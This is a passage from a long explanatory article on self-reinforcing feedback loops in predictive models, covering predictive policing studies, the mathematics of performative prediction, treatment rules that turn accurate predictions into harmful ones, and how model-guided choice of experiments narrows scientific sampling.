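Suppose both areas have a crime rate of 10%, and officers make 900 patrols in A and 100 in B. The method keeps 9 of the 90 crimes they find in A and 9 of the 10 they find in B, so the record correctly shows the two areas as equal. If B's rate were 11%, the method would keep 9.9 crimes from B on average, which preserves the true ratio of 10 to 11. The method is related to inverse-probability weighting, but it drops observations instead of giving them less weight. In the example with equal rates, it discards 82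 of the 100 crimes found.

A department could filter the data this way without access to the software's inner workings. The researchers tested the filter by running PredPol's algorithm 300 times over a simulated year. When the data was unfiltered, the division of patrols varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct shares. Filtering made it fluctuate around those shares, though it was still noisy.

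The repair corrects for how often officers visit an area, but not for what they do there. If they stop more people in A than in B for the same behaviour, that difference will remain in the record. Like any correction for detection effort, the repair also requires officers to patrol both areas at least occasionally.

### What residents' reports change

Many police records come from residents, who may report a burglary whether or not an officer is nearby. In Ensign and colleagues' model without the repair, these reports weaken the runaway feedback loop but do not remove it.

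Their formula for the long-run share shows how large the difference can be. The last column below applies it to a record that gives equal weight to crimes residents report and crimes officers find, assuming both match the true crime rates.

| Areas | Correct share for the area with more crime | Officers' finds only | Finds and reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates of 10% and 11% | 52.4% | 100% | 53.6% |
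| Oakland's top and second areas | 56.7% | 100% | 59.9% |
| Oakland's top and random areas | 61.0% | 100% | 65.9% |

Reports reduce a complete runaway to an excess of one to five percentage points. In these examples, the excess is largest where the areas differ most, which is also where a forecast would be most useful. But in simulations, PredPol's own algorithm seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reports.

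The source of the records is therefore crucial, and the developers focused mainly on it in their reply to the Oakland study. In Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, a PredPol representative said that the company did not predict drug crimes because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) reports that PredPol has also denied using arrests or traffic citations. The makers of HunchLab, a rival product, likewise said they relied on victims' reports of property and violent crime.

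This is a good reason not to treat the Oakland simulation as a description of PredPol's product. But it depends on the same underlying mechanism, since selective enforcement matters only if records of what officers find can mislead a model. The boundary may also have been less firm than the company suggested. Isaac cites emails from 2012 and 2013 in which a PredPol lobbyist told the San Francisco police that the company's software could predict drug crime.

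Developers also argued that patrols deter crime. If they do, a patrolled area could produce fewer crime records, which would lower its risk score and send officers elsewhere. Simulations cannot show whether patrols prevent more records than they create, because the researchers set both numbers in advance.

### The randomised trial in Los Angeles

In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler analysed a field trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol when they had time. A random draw determined whether the map came from the algorithm or a human crime analyst, and the officers did not know which.

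Over 510 days of usable data, officers made about twice as many arrests inside the boxes when the algorithm had chosen them as when analysts had. The racial make-up of those arrested did not differ significantly between the two. The algorithm's boxes had more crime, which seems to explain the extra arrests. In two divisions, arrests per crime were about the same in both sets of boxes. In the third, they were lower in the algorithm's boxes, at 8.5% compared with 14.9%. Total arrests in each division stayed level or fell slightly.

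The doubling of arrests shows how a loop could start, because a model trained on arrests would have had twice as many in its data from the places it recommended. The model in the trial was instead trained on reported crimes to predict burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

The trial was not designed to detect a slow drift. Each day was randomly assigned to the algorithm's maps or the analysts' maps, so the two sets of days shared the same city and accumulated records. If months of patrols had skewed those records, the skew would have affected both. The comparison also shows only whether the algorithm's maps made arrests more biased than the analysts' maps did, and both could have led to biased arrests.

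Results on deterrence varied. At an average level of patrolling, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts', but the estimates were too imprecise to tell the two apart. Akpinar and colleagues summarise two other trials. In Shreveport, Louisiana, researchers found no statistical evidence that patrols in predicted locations reduced crime. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) reports that serious violent crime in Pittsburgh fell by 24% in long-standing hot spots and by 34% in temporary ones. Officers there made only four arrests during 20,000 patrols, far too few for arrest records to drive a runaway feedback loop.

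### Boxes that officers stopped seeing

Jabri's study of a US jurisdiction of more than a million people provides the most direct evidence on how patrols change a model's input. Until 20 November 2019, PredPol chose the boxes on officers' maps from records of aggravated assaults, car break-ins, vehicle thefts, robberies and calls about gunshots. The department then added burglaries of homes and businesses, which changed the boxes. The software kept calculating in the background the boxes it would have chosen without the burglary data.

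Jabri could therefore compare boxes on the officers' maps before the change with boxes that the same rule picked afterwards but officers no longer received. The analysis adjusted for each box's usual crime rate and recent crimes, and for the overlap between the old boxes and the new maps.

When boxes were on the map, recorded serious property and violent crime was lower by about 2.9 incidents per 1,000 boxes in each shift, or around 30%. Crime did not seem to move into neighbouring boxes. Calls about gunshots rose by almost 0.6 per 1,000, a large increase on an average of about 0.5. Perhaps residents called more readily with police nearby, or officers heard the shots themselves.

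The feedback ran in both directions, since fewer serious crimes would lower a box's score and more calls about gunshots would raise it. Jabri concludes that the direction depends on which types of crime go into the forecast. In this jurisdiction, the fall in serious crimes was about five times as large as the rise in gunshot calls. If the software gave each record similar weight, the overall effect was probably to send patrols elsewhere rather than keep them in the same boxes.

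The boxes changed often. In a little over nine months, the old rule picked 1,924 boxes at least once. It picked almost half of them for fewer than six day shifts, and about 6% for more than 100. This is evidence against patrols being permanently fixed on individual boxes, but they could still rotate among boxes in the same few neighbourhoods.

The study has data on where the maps directed officers, but not on where they actually went. The estimated reduction in serious crime is also imprecise, with a 95% margin of error that runs from almost nothing to about 60%. A comparison over several months cannot show what years of retraining would do.

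Traffic offences are a more likely source of a runaway feedback loop, because they are recorded mainly when an officer is there to notice them. Jabri found weaker evidence that traffic incidents rose in the boxes on the map, and that the additional traffic arrests fell disproportionately on Black people. The department did not use traffic incidents in its forecasts. If it had, the extra stops would have helped to justify sending the next patrol to the same places.

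### When victims report unequally

If forecasts used only victims' reports, the crimes officers find would no longer affect the next forecast, but the reports may also give a distorted picture. Akpinar and colleagues tested this with a simulation of Bogotá, Colombia. A survey of about 10,000 residents had asked whether they had been victims of crime that year and, if so, whether they had told the police. The share of victims who had told the police ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's 19 districts.

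The researchers generated six years of artificial crimes to match the survey's crime rates, then deleted the unreported ones. They trained an aftershock model like PredPol's on the reported crimes and had it pick the 50 highest-risk kilometre-wide squares for each day of a test period. As a benchmark, they trained the same kind of model on all the crimes.

Usaquén had the highest crime rate and the lowest reporting rate, and the model trained on reports gave it only about 20% of the hot spots it should have had. Kennedy, where people reported 28% of crimes, got 126% of the hot spots it should have had. A square in the district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before the model selected it as a hot spot. The model trained on all crimes showed no such pattern, so the errors came from the reporting rates rather than the aftershock formula. A simple moving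 average produced similar errors.

Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate roughly corrected the number of hot spots in each district, but not always their location, because it raises every square in a district by the same factor even though more crimes go unreported in some squares than in others. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes a more modest check that compares an area's reporting pattern with those of similar areas. An unusual pattern is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't show how much crime goes unreported.

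The Bogotá simulation included no patrols, so it shows a lasting error rather than a growing one. Retraining would not fix that error, because each new batch of reports has the same gaps. To find out whether the error would grow, researchers would also need to know how patrols affect people's willingness to call the police.

Evidence on whether policing increases crime reporting is mixed. Isaac cites a study of large US cities in which a 10% increase in police officers per resident was associated with a 1.54% increase in the reporting rate for household thefts. Another study estimated that Milwaukee lost 22,200 emergency calls from minority neighbourhoods after police officers beat Frank Jude. More policing could therefore increase reports in one place and reduce them in another. Reporting rates also may not always be lower in Black neighbourhoods. Akpinar and colleagues cite a US study in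 which assaults with a Black victim and a Black offender had the highest reporting rate of any racial combination.

People who plan patrols could allow for these differences. A registered experiment, *Selection Neglect in Policing Decisions*, is designed to test whether they do by rewarding participants for patrolling the neighbourhood with the most crime, including unreported crime.

### The same loop without the newer software

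Police sent patrols to hot spots long before PredPol, often using simple maps of recent crimes. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) asked whether these older methods avoid the loop in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*. They simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore, using real crime records and either 40 or 400 officers. Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting each crime in their neighbourhood, so two officers together would detect 75%. In half of the eight settings, residents also reported 40% of crimes.

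The older methods had similar problems. On average, PredPol's algorithm detected the largest share of crimes in seven settings and had the smallest racial gap in patrols in five. But its bias grew faster, which suggests it could do worse over a longer period. On the last day, a simple crime map based on a year of records detected the most crime in six settings.

In some settings, patrols drifted towards White neighbourhoods, unlike in the Oakland study. A feedback loop strengthens whatever pattern the records and the model produce, and that pattern differs between cities and types of crime. The Baltimore simulation treats recorded crimes as if they were all the crimes that happened and leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent as much crime as Jabri's estimates suggest, the simulation exaggerates how fast the bias would grow.

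These results also suggest that the feedback loop will continue if a department gives up predictive software but goes back to mapping its own records.

### Use and regulation in 2025 and 2026

The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in April 2020, citing budget pressures during the pandemic, and Santa Cruz, another early user, banned predictive policing that June. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. Parts of the business went to SoundThinking, which sells the ShotSpotter gunshot detectors. SoundThinking already owned the software that began as HunchLab, which it now markets as ResourceRouter.

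Other departments have continued to use predictive tools. Semsar and colleagues write that Baltimore's police have used them since about 2018 without first evaluating how they might perform there over the long term. The researchers recommend that cities simulate such a system with their own data before adopting it.

The European Union's AI Act has prohibited one form of predictive policing since 2 February 2025. Police may not use AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits. AI may still support a human assessment of whether somebody was involved in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. Systems that also use other information to predict whether a person will offend fall under the Act's rules for high-risk AI instead of the ban.

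Forecasts about places generally fall outside the ban because they do not score a person. A map like PredPol's would therefore usually be lawful under this provision, however far feedback had skewed it. That could change if police used the map to judge individuals, for example by raising a person's risk score because they live in a highlighted box.

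## Predictions that change the outcome they predict

Police who follow a patrol map may prevent a burglary, or they may record a drug offence that nobody would otherwise have noticed. Either way, the forecast changes the crime figures it is meant to predict, and retraining carries that change into the next forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses mathematically whether repeated retraining settles on a stable model when the model alters its own data, and whether that model is a good one.

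Long before machine learning, economists debated whether publishing a forecast would make it wrong. A survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) begins with Oskar Morgenstern, who claimed in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would set off activity that made it wrong. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can still come true.

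Suppose a forecast of a candidate's vote share influences voters. The result cannot be lower than a forecast of 0% or higher than a forecast of 100%. If small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the result, a graph of the result against the forecast must therefore meet the line where the two are equal. A forecast at that point comes true even after everyone has read it. This proves that such a forecast exists, but it does not provide a way to find it or establish whether publishing it would be wise.

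### A stable model and the best model

Ordinary machine learning assumes that a model has no effect on its data. Perdomo and colleagues replace this assumption with a distribution map, written D(θ), where θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. For each model, the map gives the data that would result from using it. The error that matters is then:

error in use = average error of model θ on data from D(θ)

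The model appears twice in this formula because it makes the predictions and also shapes the data that test them. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it brings about returns the same model. The performatively optimal model is the one with the lowest error in use, and it can differ from a stable one.

An organisation can check whether a model is stable by retraining it and seeing whether it changes, but checking whether it is the best model would require the data that every other model would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, in which "what we hear doesn't challenge our beliefs". A stable model is therefore one way for self-confirming data to persist, since new data gives the organisation no reason to change the model.

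A toy example from Perdomo and colleagues, given here with illustrative numbers, shows the difference. Two kinds of case are equally common. With no model in use, an event happens in 70% of the first kind and 30% of the second. The model predicts rates of 50% plus θ for the first kind and 50% minus θ for the second. Once it is in use, the real rates become 70% plus θ/5 and 30% minus θ/5.

| Model | θ | Prediction for the first kind | Actual rate | Average squared error |
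|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before any model was in use | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Best | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The best model has the lowest error because it exaggerates. Its predictions push the real rates closer to 0% and 100%, where events are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning, which improves predictions about the world as it is. "Best" here means only that the model has the lowest error. If the event were a loan default, the best model would cause more defaults among the riskier borrowers than the stable model would.

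In this example the stable model is close to the best one, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the two can be far apart. The paper identifies conditions under which the error in use is bowl-shaped, so an algorithm can search for the best model directly instead of retraining until the model stops changing.

### When retraining settles

The central theorem of Perdomo and colleagues guarantees that retraining settles on a single stable model if:

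ε < γ / L

The sensitivity, ε, measures how far the data can move when the model's numbers change by one unit. The distance between two sets of data is the average distance that points would have to travel to turn one set into the other. The curvature, γ, is a minimum for how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from its best setting. The smoothness, L, limits how fast the slope of the error can change. (The paper writes β for smoothness, but β has another meaning below.)

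Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εL/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, ten rounds remove more than 99.9% of the original distance. For a forecast of a single number judged by squared error, γ and L are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1, which means that raising the forecast by one unit must move the average outcome by less than one unit.

Intuitively, retraining moves the model towards the best fit for the current data, but using the new model changes the data again. If the error curves sharply enough (large γ), the first effect outweighs the second and the model settles. The stable model may not be the best one, but the two differ by at most 2Kε/γ, where K is the fastest rate at which the error can change as the data change. They are nearly the same when the model has little influence on the data (small ε).

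Perdomo and colleagues also proved that none of the theorem's conditions can be dropped. For example, if the error has no curvature, retraining can jump between two extremes forever, no matter how weak the model's influence is.

Sharp cutoffs, which are common in practice, can also keep predictions from settling. Suppose a hospital gives preventive care to a group of patients whenever their predicted risk is at least 50%. They all stay well with the care and all fall ill without it. If the first model predicts 100%, everyone gets care and nobody falls ill, so the retrained model predicts 0%. Nobody then gets care, everyone falls ill, and the next model predicts 100% again. No prediction is stable, because even a tiny change that crosses the cutoff reverses the outcome.

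### When the model has more influence than the facts

The theorem offers no guarantee when a model's influence is strong, as it may be when a forecast determines where most inspectors go. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, examines this case by assuming that the expected outcome has two parts:

expected outcome = α f\* + β h

Here, h is the prediction in use. The stable signal, f\*, does not depend on the model, and its strength, α, must be above zero. The feedback strength, β, is how much the outcome rises for each unit of the prediction. Hardt's example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes those with high predicted watch times. The stable signal might be the video's quality.

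The formula also fits a simple collection loop. Suppose a city forecasts how many food violations its inspectors will record in a district each week. Residents' complaints lead to 0.2 recorded violations a week whatever the forecast (α = 0.2 and f\* = 1). The city also sends more inspectors where the forecast is higher, and these inspectors record 0.9 additional violations for each violation forecast (β = 0.9).

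Squared error is lowest when the prediction equals the average outcome, so the next forecast will be 0.2 + 0.9h. A stable forecast must reproduce itself:

h = α f\* + β h

h − β h = α f\*

h = α f\* / (1 − β)

With these numbers, the stable forecast is 0.2 / 0.1 = 2 violations a week. That is ten times what complaints alone would have put on record, yet it exactly matches the number recorded. The 0.2 from complaints raises the forecast by 0.2, which leads inspectors to find another 0.18, then another 0.162, and so on, with the total approaching 2.

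If β is 1.5, each increase in the forecast leads to an even larger increase in recorded violations, and retraining diverges. In a real city, the growth would stop when inspectors ran out of time or violations. Hardt's remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty for large predictions to the error that training minimises. Developers normally use it to keep a model from fitting noise, but here it restrains the feedback. With a penalty of δ times the squared prediction, the next forecast is the average outcome divided by 1 + δ, and the forecast settles at:

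h = α f\* / (1 + δ − β)

Retraining reaches this point from any starting forecast if β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. Each forecast in the table starts at zero.

| Rounds of retraining | β = 0.9 | β = 1.5 | β = 1.5 with a penalty of δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.069 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.076 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 22.7 | 0.080 |
| 20 | 1.76 | 1,330 | 0.080 |
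| Long run | 2 | No limit | 0.08 |

The penalty increases stability but reduces accuracy. When the forecast is 0.08, inspectors and complaints together produce 0.2 + 1.5 × 0.08 = 0.32 recorded violations, four times the forecast.

The forecasts still rank the districts correctly. If complaints in a second district lead to 0.4 recorded violations and β is the same, its forecast will be twice the first district's once retraining settles, if it settles at all. This holds with or without the penalty. Hardt concludes that retraining recovers the direction of the stable signal but not its size. On a platform where clicks depend 90% on the model's ranking and 10% on quality, repeated retraining would eventually rank items by quality.

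This result is more hopeful than those of the runaway policing models, but an error in the first forecast can take a long time to shrink. With β = 0.9, each round removes a tenth of the remaining error, so removing nine-tenths of the original error takes 22 rounds, or 22 years for a city that retrains once a year.

The result also depends on α being above zero. In the earlier two-district example, visits followed the records, with α at 0 and β at 1, so no independent signal pulled the split of visits back towards 50%. In the policing models, residents' reports supply such a signal.

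If an organisation needs only a ranking, it can rescale all the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round instead of adding a penalty. Hardt proves that the ranking then converges on the stable signal for any positive β that is the same for every case. Convergence slows as β grows relative to α.

Keeping old data can slow the correction of errors far more. Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models trained partly on text that earlier versions wrote. If 10% of each round's training data is fresh human text and the rest comes from the latest model, the error shrinks by a tenth each round. If developers instead add data in those proportions to a pool that starts with one round's worth, and never discard any, about half the original error remains after 1,000 rounds. Police and inspection records usually accumulate this way too.

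### Measuring the feedback

The stable forecast of 2 would pass a check against new records, but its accuracy doesn't reveal that nine-tenths of it comes from feedback. Hardt shows that the history of the forecasts can reveal this. Each change in the forecast causes the next one, so the ratio of two successive changes gives β. Calculating it takes only three successive models, or two rounds of retraining.

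In the first column of the table above, the forecast goes from 0 to 0.20 to 0.38. The second change divided by the first is 0.18 / 0.20 = 0.9, which is β. Subtracting the feedback from the last forecast leaves 0.38 − 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.20, the contribution of complaints. With a penalty, β is the ratio of the changes multiplied by 1 + δ. In the last column, the changes are 0.05 and 0.01875, so the ratio is 0.375 and β is 0.375 × 4 = 1.5.

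The calculation works even if retraining would never settle, so a city could stop after two rounds and calculate the stable forecast directly, though this isn't always a good idea. With β = 1.5 and no penalty, the formula gives a stable forecast of −0.4, which is impossible for a count and would rank the districts in reverse. The estimate of 0.20 for the complaints is more useful.

An organisation that has kept its old models could try this without a new experiment, but its records may not meet the method's assumptions. Each model must have been trained only on data gathered under the previous one, and the stable signal and β must stay the same from one round to the next.

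Suppose the number of violations that complaints reveal rises from 0.20 to 0.25 before the second round. The forecast then goes from 0 to 0.20 to 0.43, so the ratio of the changes is 1.15. The city would conclude that its forecasts were about to grow without limit, although β is still 0.9. Chance variation causes similar errors, especially once the forecast has nearly settled and the changes are small.

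### Where the ranking goes wrong

The feedback may be stronger in some places than in others. An inspector who looks harder will probably find more in a district of busy restaurant kitchens than in a district of bakeries. Hardt's analysis allows for this by giving each case its own β, so the stable forecasts no longer have to follow the stable signal.

| District | Recorded because of complaints | β | Stable forecast | Stable forecast with a penalty of δ = 3 |
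|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.086 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.9 | 2.00 | 0.065 |

A has 1.5 times as many violations as B by the independent measure, but its stable forecast is less than a third of B's. Both forecasts are accurate, so further retraining would not correct the ranking. The penalty corrects it here because a large δ reduces the effect of the differences in β. But if complaints in A led to 0.21 recorded violations instead of 0.30, closer to B's figure, A's forecast with the penalty would be 0.060, still below B's.

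The two-round calculation can estimate a separate β for each case whose forecast has changed, as long as β and the signal stay constant. An analyst could then use the forecasts' history to recover the correct order of A and B, though this would take much more data than estimating one β for the whole city.

Hardt's proof also assumes overlap, meaning that every kind of case keeps appearing in the data. The proof allows the model's use to change how often each kind appears by any amount short of eliminating it, because a flexible enough model can fit each kind separately. With unlimited data, the model predicts the right average for a district even if that district has a thousandth as many records as another. But if a kind of case disappears, as when a hospital tests nobody below a cutoff, the theorem no longer determines the prediction for it, and retraining can't overcome strong feedback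 there.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), explains that data gathered under a single model contains only one prediction for each kind of case. If a school district always predicts that students with a certain record will probably drop out, and always gives them extra help, even complete data cannot show how they would have fared with a different prediction. Hardt's calculation avoids this problem because retraining changes the prediction.

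### A treatment rule that harms patients

When a prediction decides who gets treatment, self-confirming data can hide serious harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients near the end of life. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise the centre to use it less. The centre decides to reserve it for patients with the longest expected survival, who seem most likely to find it worth the burden.

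Researchers at the centre train a model on past records to predict from a tumour's growth rate whether a patient will live another six months. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so the centre stops giving them radiotherapy and treats only patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, and in the example slow-growing ones do not respond at all, so the patients who are still treated do not benefit.

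The centre tests the model by measuring its discrimination, which is how well it separates patients who survive from patients who die. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better predicted outcome than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counted as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The numbers below are invented and assume 100 patients of each kind.

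| Who gets radiotherapy | Survivors with slow-growing tumours | Survivors with fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

The new rule causes 20 deaths, and the model's score improves. The model had already predicted that these patients would die sooner, so their deaths widen the gap between the groups.

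A useful model can have the opposite problem and look worse once doctors use it. Suppose 40 of 100 high-risk people and 10 of 100 low-risk people have a heart attack when nobody gets a preventive drug. If doctors use a model to give the drug to the high-risk group and halve its heart attacks, they prevent 20 heart attacks, but the model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60. An administrator who judged both models by AUC would keep the radiotherapy rule and withdraw the heart attack model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that in their setting, a change in AUC is informative only if we also know whether doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and whether the new rule treats the patients with good or bad predicted outcomes.

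A different test, calibration, measures whether events happen as often as predicted. The original radiotherapy model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, and under the new rule only 20% do, so this test detects a change. But a drop in calibration doesn't show whether patients are better or worse off. The heart attack model also becomes badly calibrated, because the drug works.

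Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after it enters use has made no difference to outcomes. If the model is calibrated on the old records, its prediction for each group equals that group's survival rate under the old rule. If it is still calibrated later, the same prediction equals the group's survival rate under the new rule, so survival hasn't changed in any group. Either every group gets the same treatment as before, or treatment changed only in groups where it doesn't affect survival.

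After retraining, even a calibration check would no longer reveal the harm. The new radiotherapy model would correctly predict 60% survival for slow-growing tumours and 20% for fast-growing ones. The centre would keep withholding radiotherapy from the same patients, so the next round of retraining would produce the same model. That model would be performatively stable and well calibrated, with a higher AUC than the original, but 20 of every 200 patients would still die for lack of effective treatment.

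The proofs cover a deliberately simple setting with one yes-or-no characteristic, in which doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. With more varied patients, benefits and harms within a group could cancel out and leave calibration unchanged. In simulations, even with ordinary treatment effects, the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1 while patients were worse off. Harmful rules also arose when treatment worked about equally well in both groups.

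Some doctors already use predictions to limit treatment, which is the use that worries van Amsterdam and colleagues. They mention the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which helps doctors avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. They don't claim that it has harmed anyone, and withholding a futile treatment can be the right decision. But Fybish and Susnjak cite research finding that self-fulfilling prophecies have influenced survival in decisions about resuscitation, which suggests that the danger is more than hypothetical.

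### Accurate predictions that are not worth having

Events can be predicted accurately even when outcomes change abruptly at a cutoff like the hospital's 50% rule. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that, however abruptly outcomes respond to predictions, an algorithm can efficiently find predictions that are calibrated, both overall and within any groups chosen in advance. The 1954 argument assumed a smooth response and showed only that a suitable forecast exists.

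The algorithm predicts one case at a time, observes the outcome and adjusts later predictions to cancel the errors so far. Each adjustment produces a new version of the predictor. For each new case, the finished predictor picks one of these versions at random and uses its prediction. The random choice matters where no single prediction would come true. In the hospital example, the predictor could give half the patients a risk of 50% and the rest a risk just below it. The first half would get care and stay well, the others would fall ill, and a risk of about 50% would be right on average.

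The hospital should not want this predictor. If the hospital told every patient that their risk was 100%, every prediction would be wrong, but everyone would get care and nobody would fall ill.

Perdomo's own example shows that calibrated predictions can do badly even when judged only on accuracy. Suppose that any forecast up to 50% makes an event one percentage point more likely than the forecast, and any higher forecast makes it one point less likely. Mixing forecasts of 50% and very slightly more is right on average, but its average squared error is 0.25, no better than forecasting 50% for a coin toss. A forecast of 0% would make the event happen 1% of the time, for an error of only 0.01, and a forecast of 100% would do equally well. The calibrated mix has nearly the highest error possible in this example.

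The forecasts of 0% and 100% are equally accurate, but the first makes the event very unlikely and the second makes it almost certain. If the event is a bankruptcy or a riot, the choice between them matters far more than the accuracy of either. Perdomo argues that people who build such predictors need to decide which outcomes they want, because matching predictions to outcomes doesn't make that choice for them.

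Perdomo also proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes, calibrated predictions of this kind are performatively stable, so the data they influence appears to confirm them, as in an echo chamber. The proof assumes that predictions affect outcomes but not the features they are based on. This is more plausible for a medical history than for a credit application, which people can rewrite. The algorithm also needs the outcome of each case it learns from, which a collection loop does not guarantee.

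### What researchers have tested

Most of this work is mathematical. Kehrenberg and colleagues found that the field has concentrated on proving that algorithms converge and has run few real-world experiments. They know of no study that has collected a full distribution map by deploying different models and recording the data each produced. Such a study would be slow, expensive and sometimes unethical, and its results would cover only the models tested.

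Researchers usually take a real dataset and add an invented rule for how people respond to a model. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining this way in 2020. They used real credit records and assumed that applicants change details such as their number of credit lines to lower their predicted risk of default. Such a simulation can show whether an algorithm works when the rule holds, but not how strongly real applicants respond.

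Slow responses are a further difficulty, because the basic theory assumes that the data settles fully after each new model and that earlier models have no lasting effect. Traffic may adjust to a navigation app within hours, but borrowers could take years to respond to a new credit model. Retraining until the model and data stop changing may take many rounds, which is easy in a simulation but could take decades at a bank. Some researchers have extended the theory to data that depends on its own past, a better fit for inspection or police records, which accumulate over time. Kehrenberg and colleagues report that retraining still settles in this case under similar conditions.

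Field evidence is easiest to get where a prediction changes the outcome but not the features. Kehrenberg and colleagues point to a few such studies with real data, although performative prediction was not the studies' main focus and the data is not public. Jabri's comparison of boxes on and off the police maps comes close to the measurement required by the theory. It found a negative effect on serious crime, which corresponds to a β below zero. With a negative β, successive forecasts alternate above and below the stable forecast, which is lower than the crime rate would be without patrols.

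## How scientific sampling narrows around a model

In science, a model distorts the evidence mainly through selection, by influencing which experiments researchers run, which objects they observe and which recorded images they keep. Unlike a crime forecast, which can change how much crime there is, a chemist's prediction cannot change whether a crystal forms.

Researchers usually work in a cycle. They list candidates, such as thousands of possible recipes for a new material, and a model trained on past results predicts how each one will turn out. They can test only a few, so they need a rule for choosing. They run the chosen experiments, add the results to the data and retrain the model. Even if every result is accurate, the rule determines whether researchers ever discover the model's mistakes.

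### Three rules for choosing the next experiment

Suppose a laboratory wants the recipe with the highest yield, the share of raw material that becomes product. Its model gives each of four recipes a predicted yield and an uncertainty, meaning roughly how far off the prediction might be. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that testing a recipe reveals its exact yield but gives no information about the other recipes.

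| Recipe | Predicted yield | Uncertainty (points) | Prediction plus uncertainty | True yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5 | 65% | 60% |
| B | 50% | 10 | 60% | 50% |
| C | 45% | 25 | 70% | 80% |
| D | 10% | 30 | 40% | 10% |

The model is right about A, B and D but badly underestimates C, the best recipe.

| Rule | First four tests | Average yield | When the laboratory discovers C |
|---|---|---|---|
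| Take the highest prediction | A, A, A, A | 60% | Never |
| Take the greatest uncertainty | D, C, B, A | 50% | Second test |
| Take the highest sum of the two | C, C, C, C | 80% | First test |

The greedy rule, which picks the option with the highest prediction, selects A. The test confirms a yield of 60%, so A still has the highest prediction and the laboratory picks it again. A real laboratory would try small variations on A instead of repeating it, but it would still have no reason to try C. Its records would show no sign of a problem, because every prediction it had checked was correct. If the model had instead predicted 95% for C, the laboratory would have tested C at once and corrected the figure. The greedy rule therefore has the same one-sided effect as the hospital's strict cutoff for testing patients.

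Always testing the option with the most uncertain prediction corrects every prediction within four tests. However, it spends the first test on D, which the model already predicted to be nearly worthless, and its average yield is lower than the greedy rule's.

The combined rule ranks each recipe by how good it could plausibly be. It works well here only because the model's uncertainty about C is appropriately large. If that uncertainty were 10 points instead of 25, C would score 55% and the laboratory would never test it. The laboratory would also never test C if it added only half of the uncertainty to each prediction. A would then score 62.5% and C 57.5%, and A would still lead with 60% after a test removed its uncertainty. A common safeguard is to increase the weight on uncertainty slowly as the experiments go on. C overtakes A once that weight passes 0.6.

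Mathematicians call a repeated choice of this kind a bandit problem if the chooser learns only the result of the option it picked. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) identifies when the greedy rule succeeds in the long run. Roughly, success depends on whether the results of the options it picks are enough to reveal errors in its predictions for the others. In the example, a test of A reveals nothing about C, but if both yields depended on the same unknown property of an ingredient, testing A could correct the prediction for C as well. The paper finds that failure tends to be more common than success in standard bandit problems. Both are common when circumstances change from one choice to the next, and earlier work that the paper cites gives strong guarantees for some problems where those circumstances are diverse enough. Changing circumstances can change which option has the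 highest predicted result, so the greedy rule tests different options even though it isn't designed to explore. The analysis also covers problems where the chooser gets some feedback beyond the result of the option it picked.

### What chemists try and what works

Chemists can narrow their own data without any software. *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (Jia, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) examined crystals that chemists grow by heating metal compounds in water with an amine, a nitrogen-containing organic molecule that helps shape the crystal. A public database held 5,010 such structures made with 415 amines. Seventy of the amines, or 17%, appeared in 79% of the structures. The pattern is consistent with chemists preferring ingredients that others have already used.

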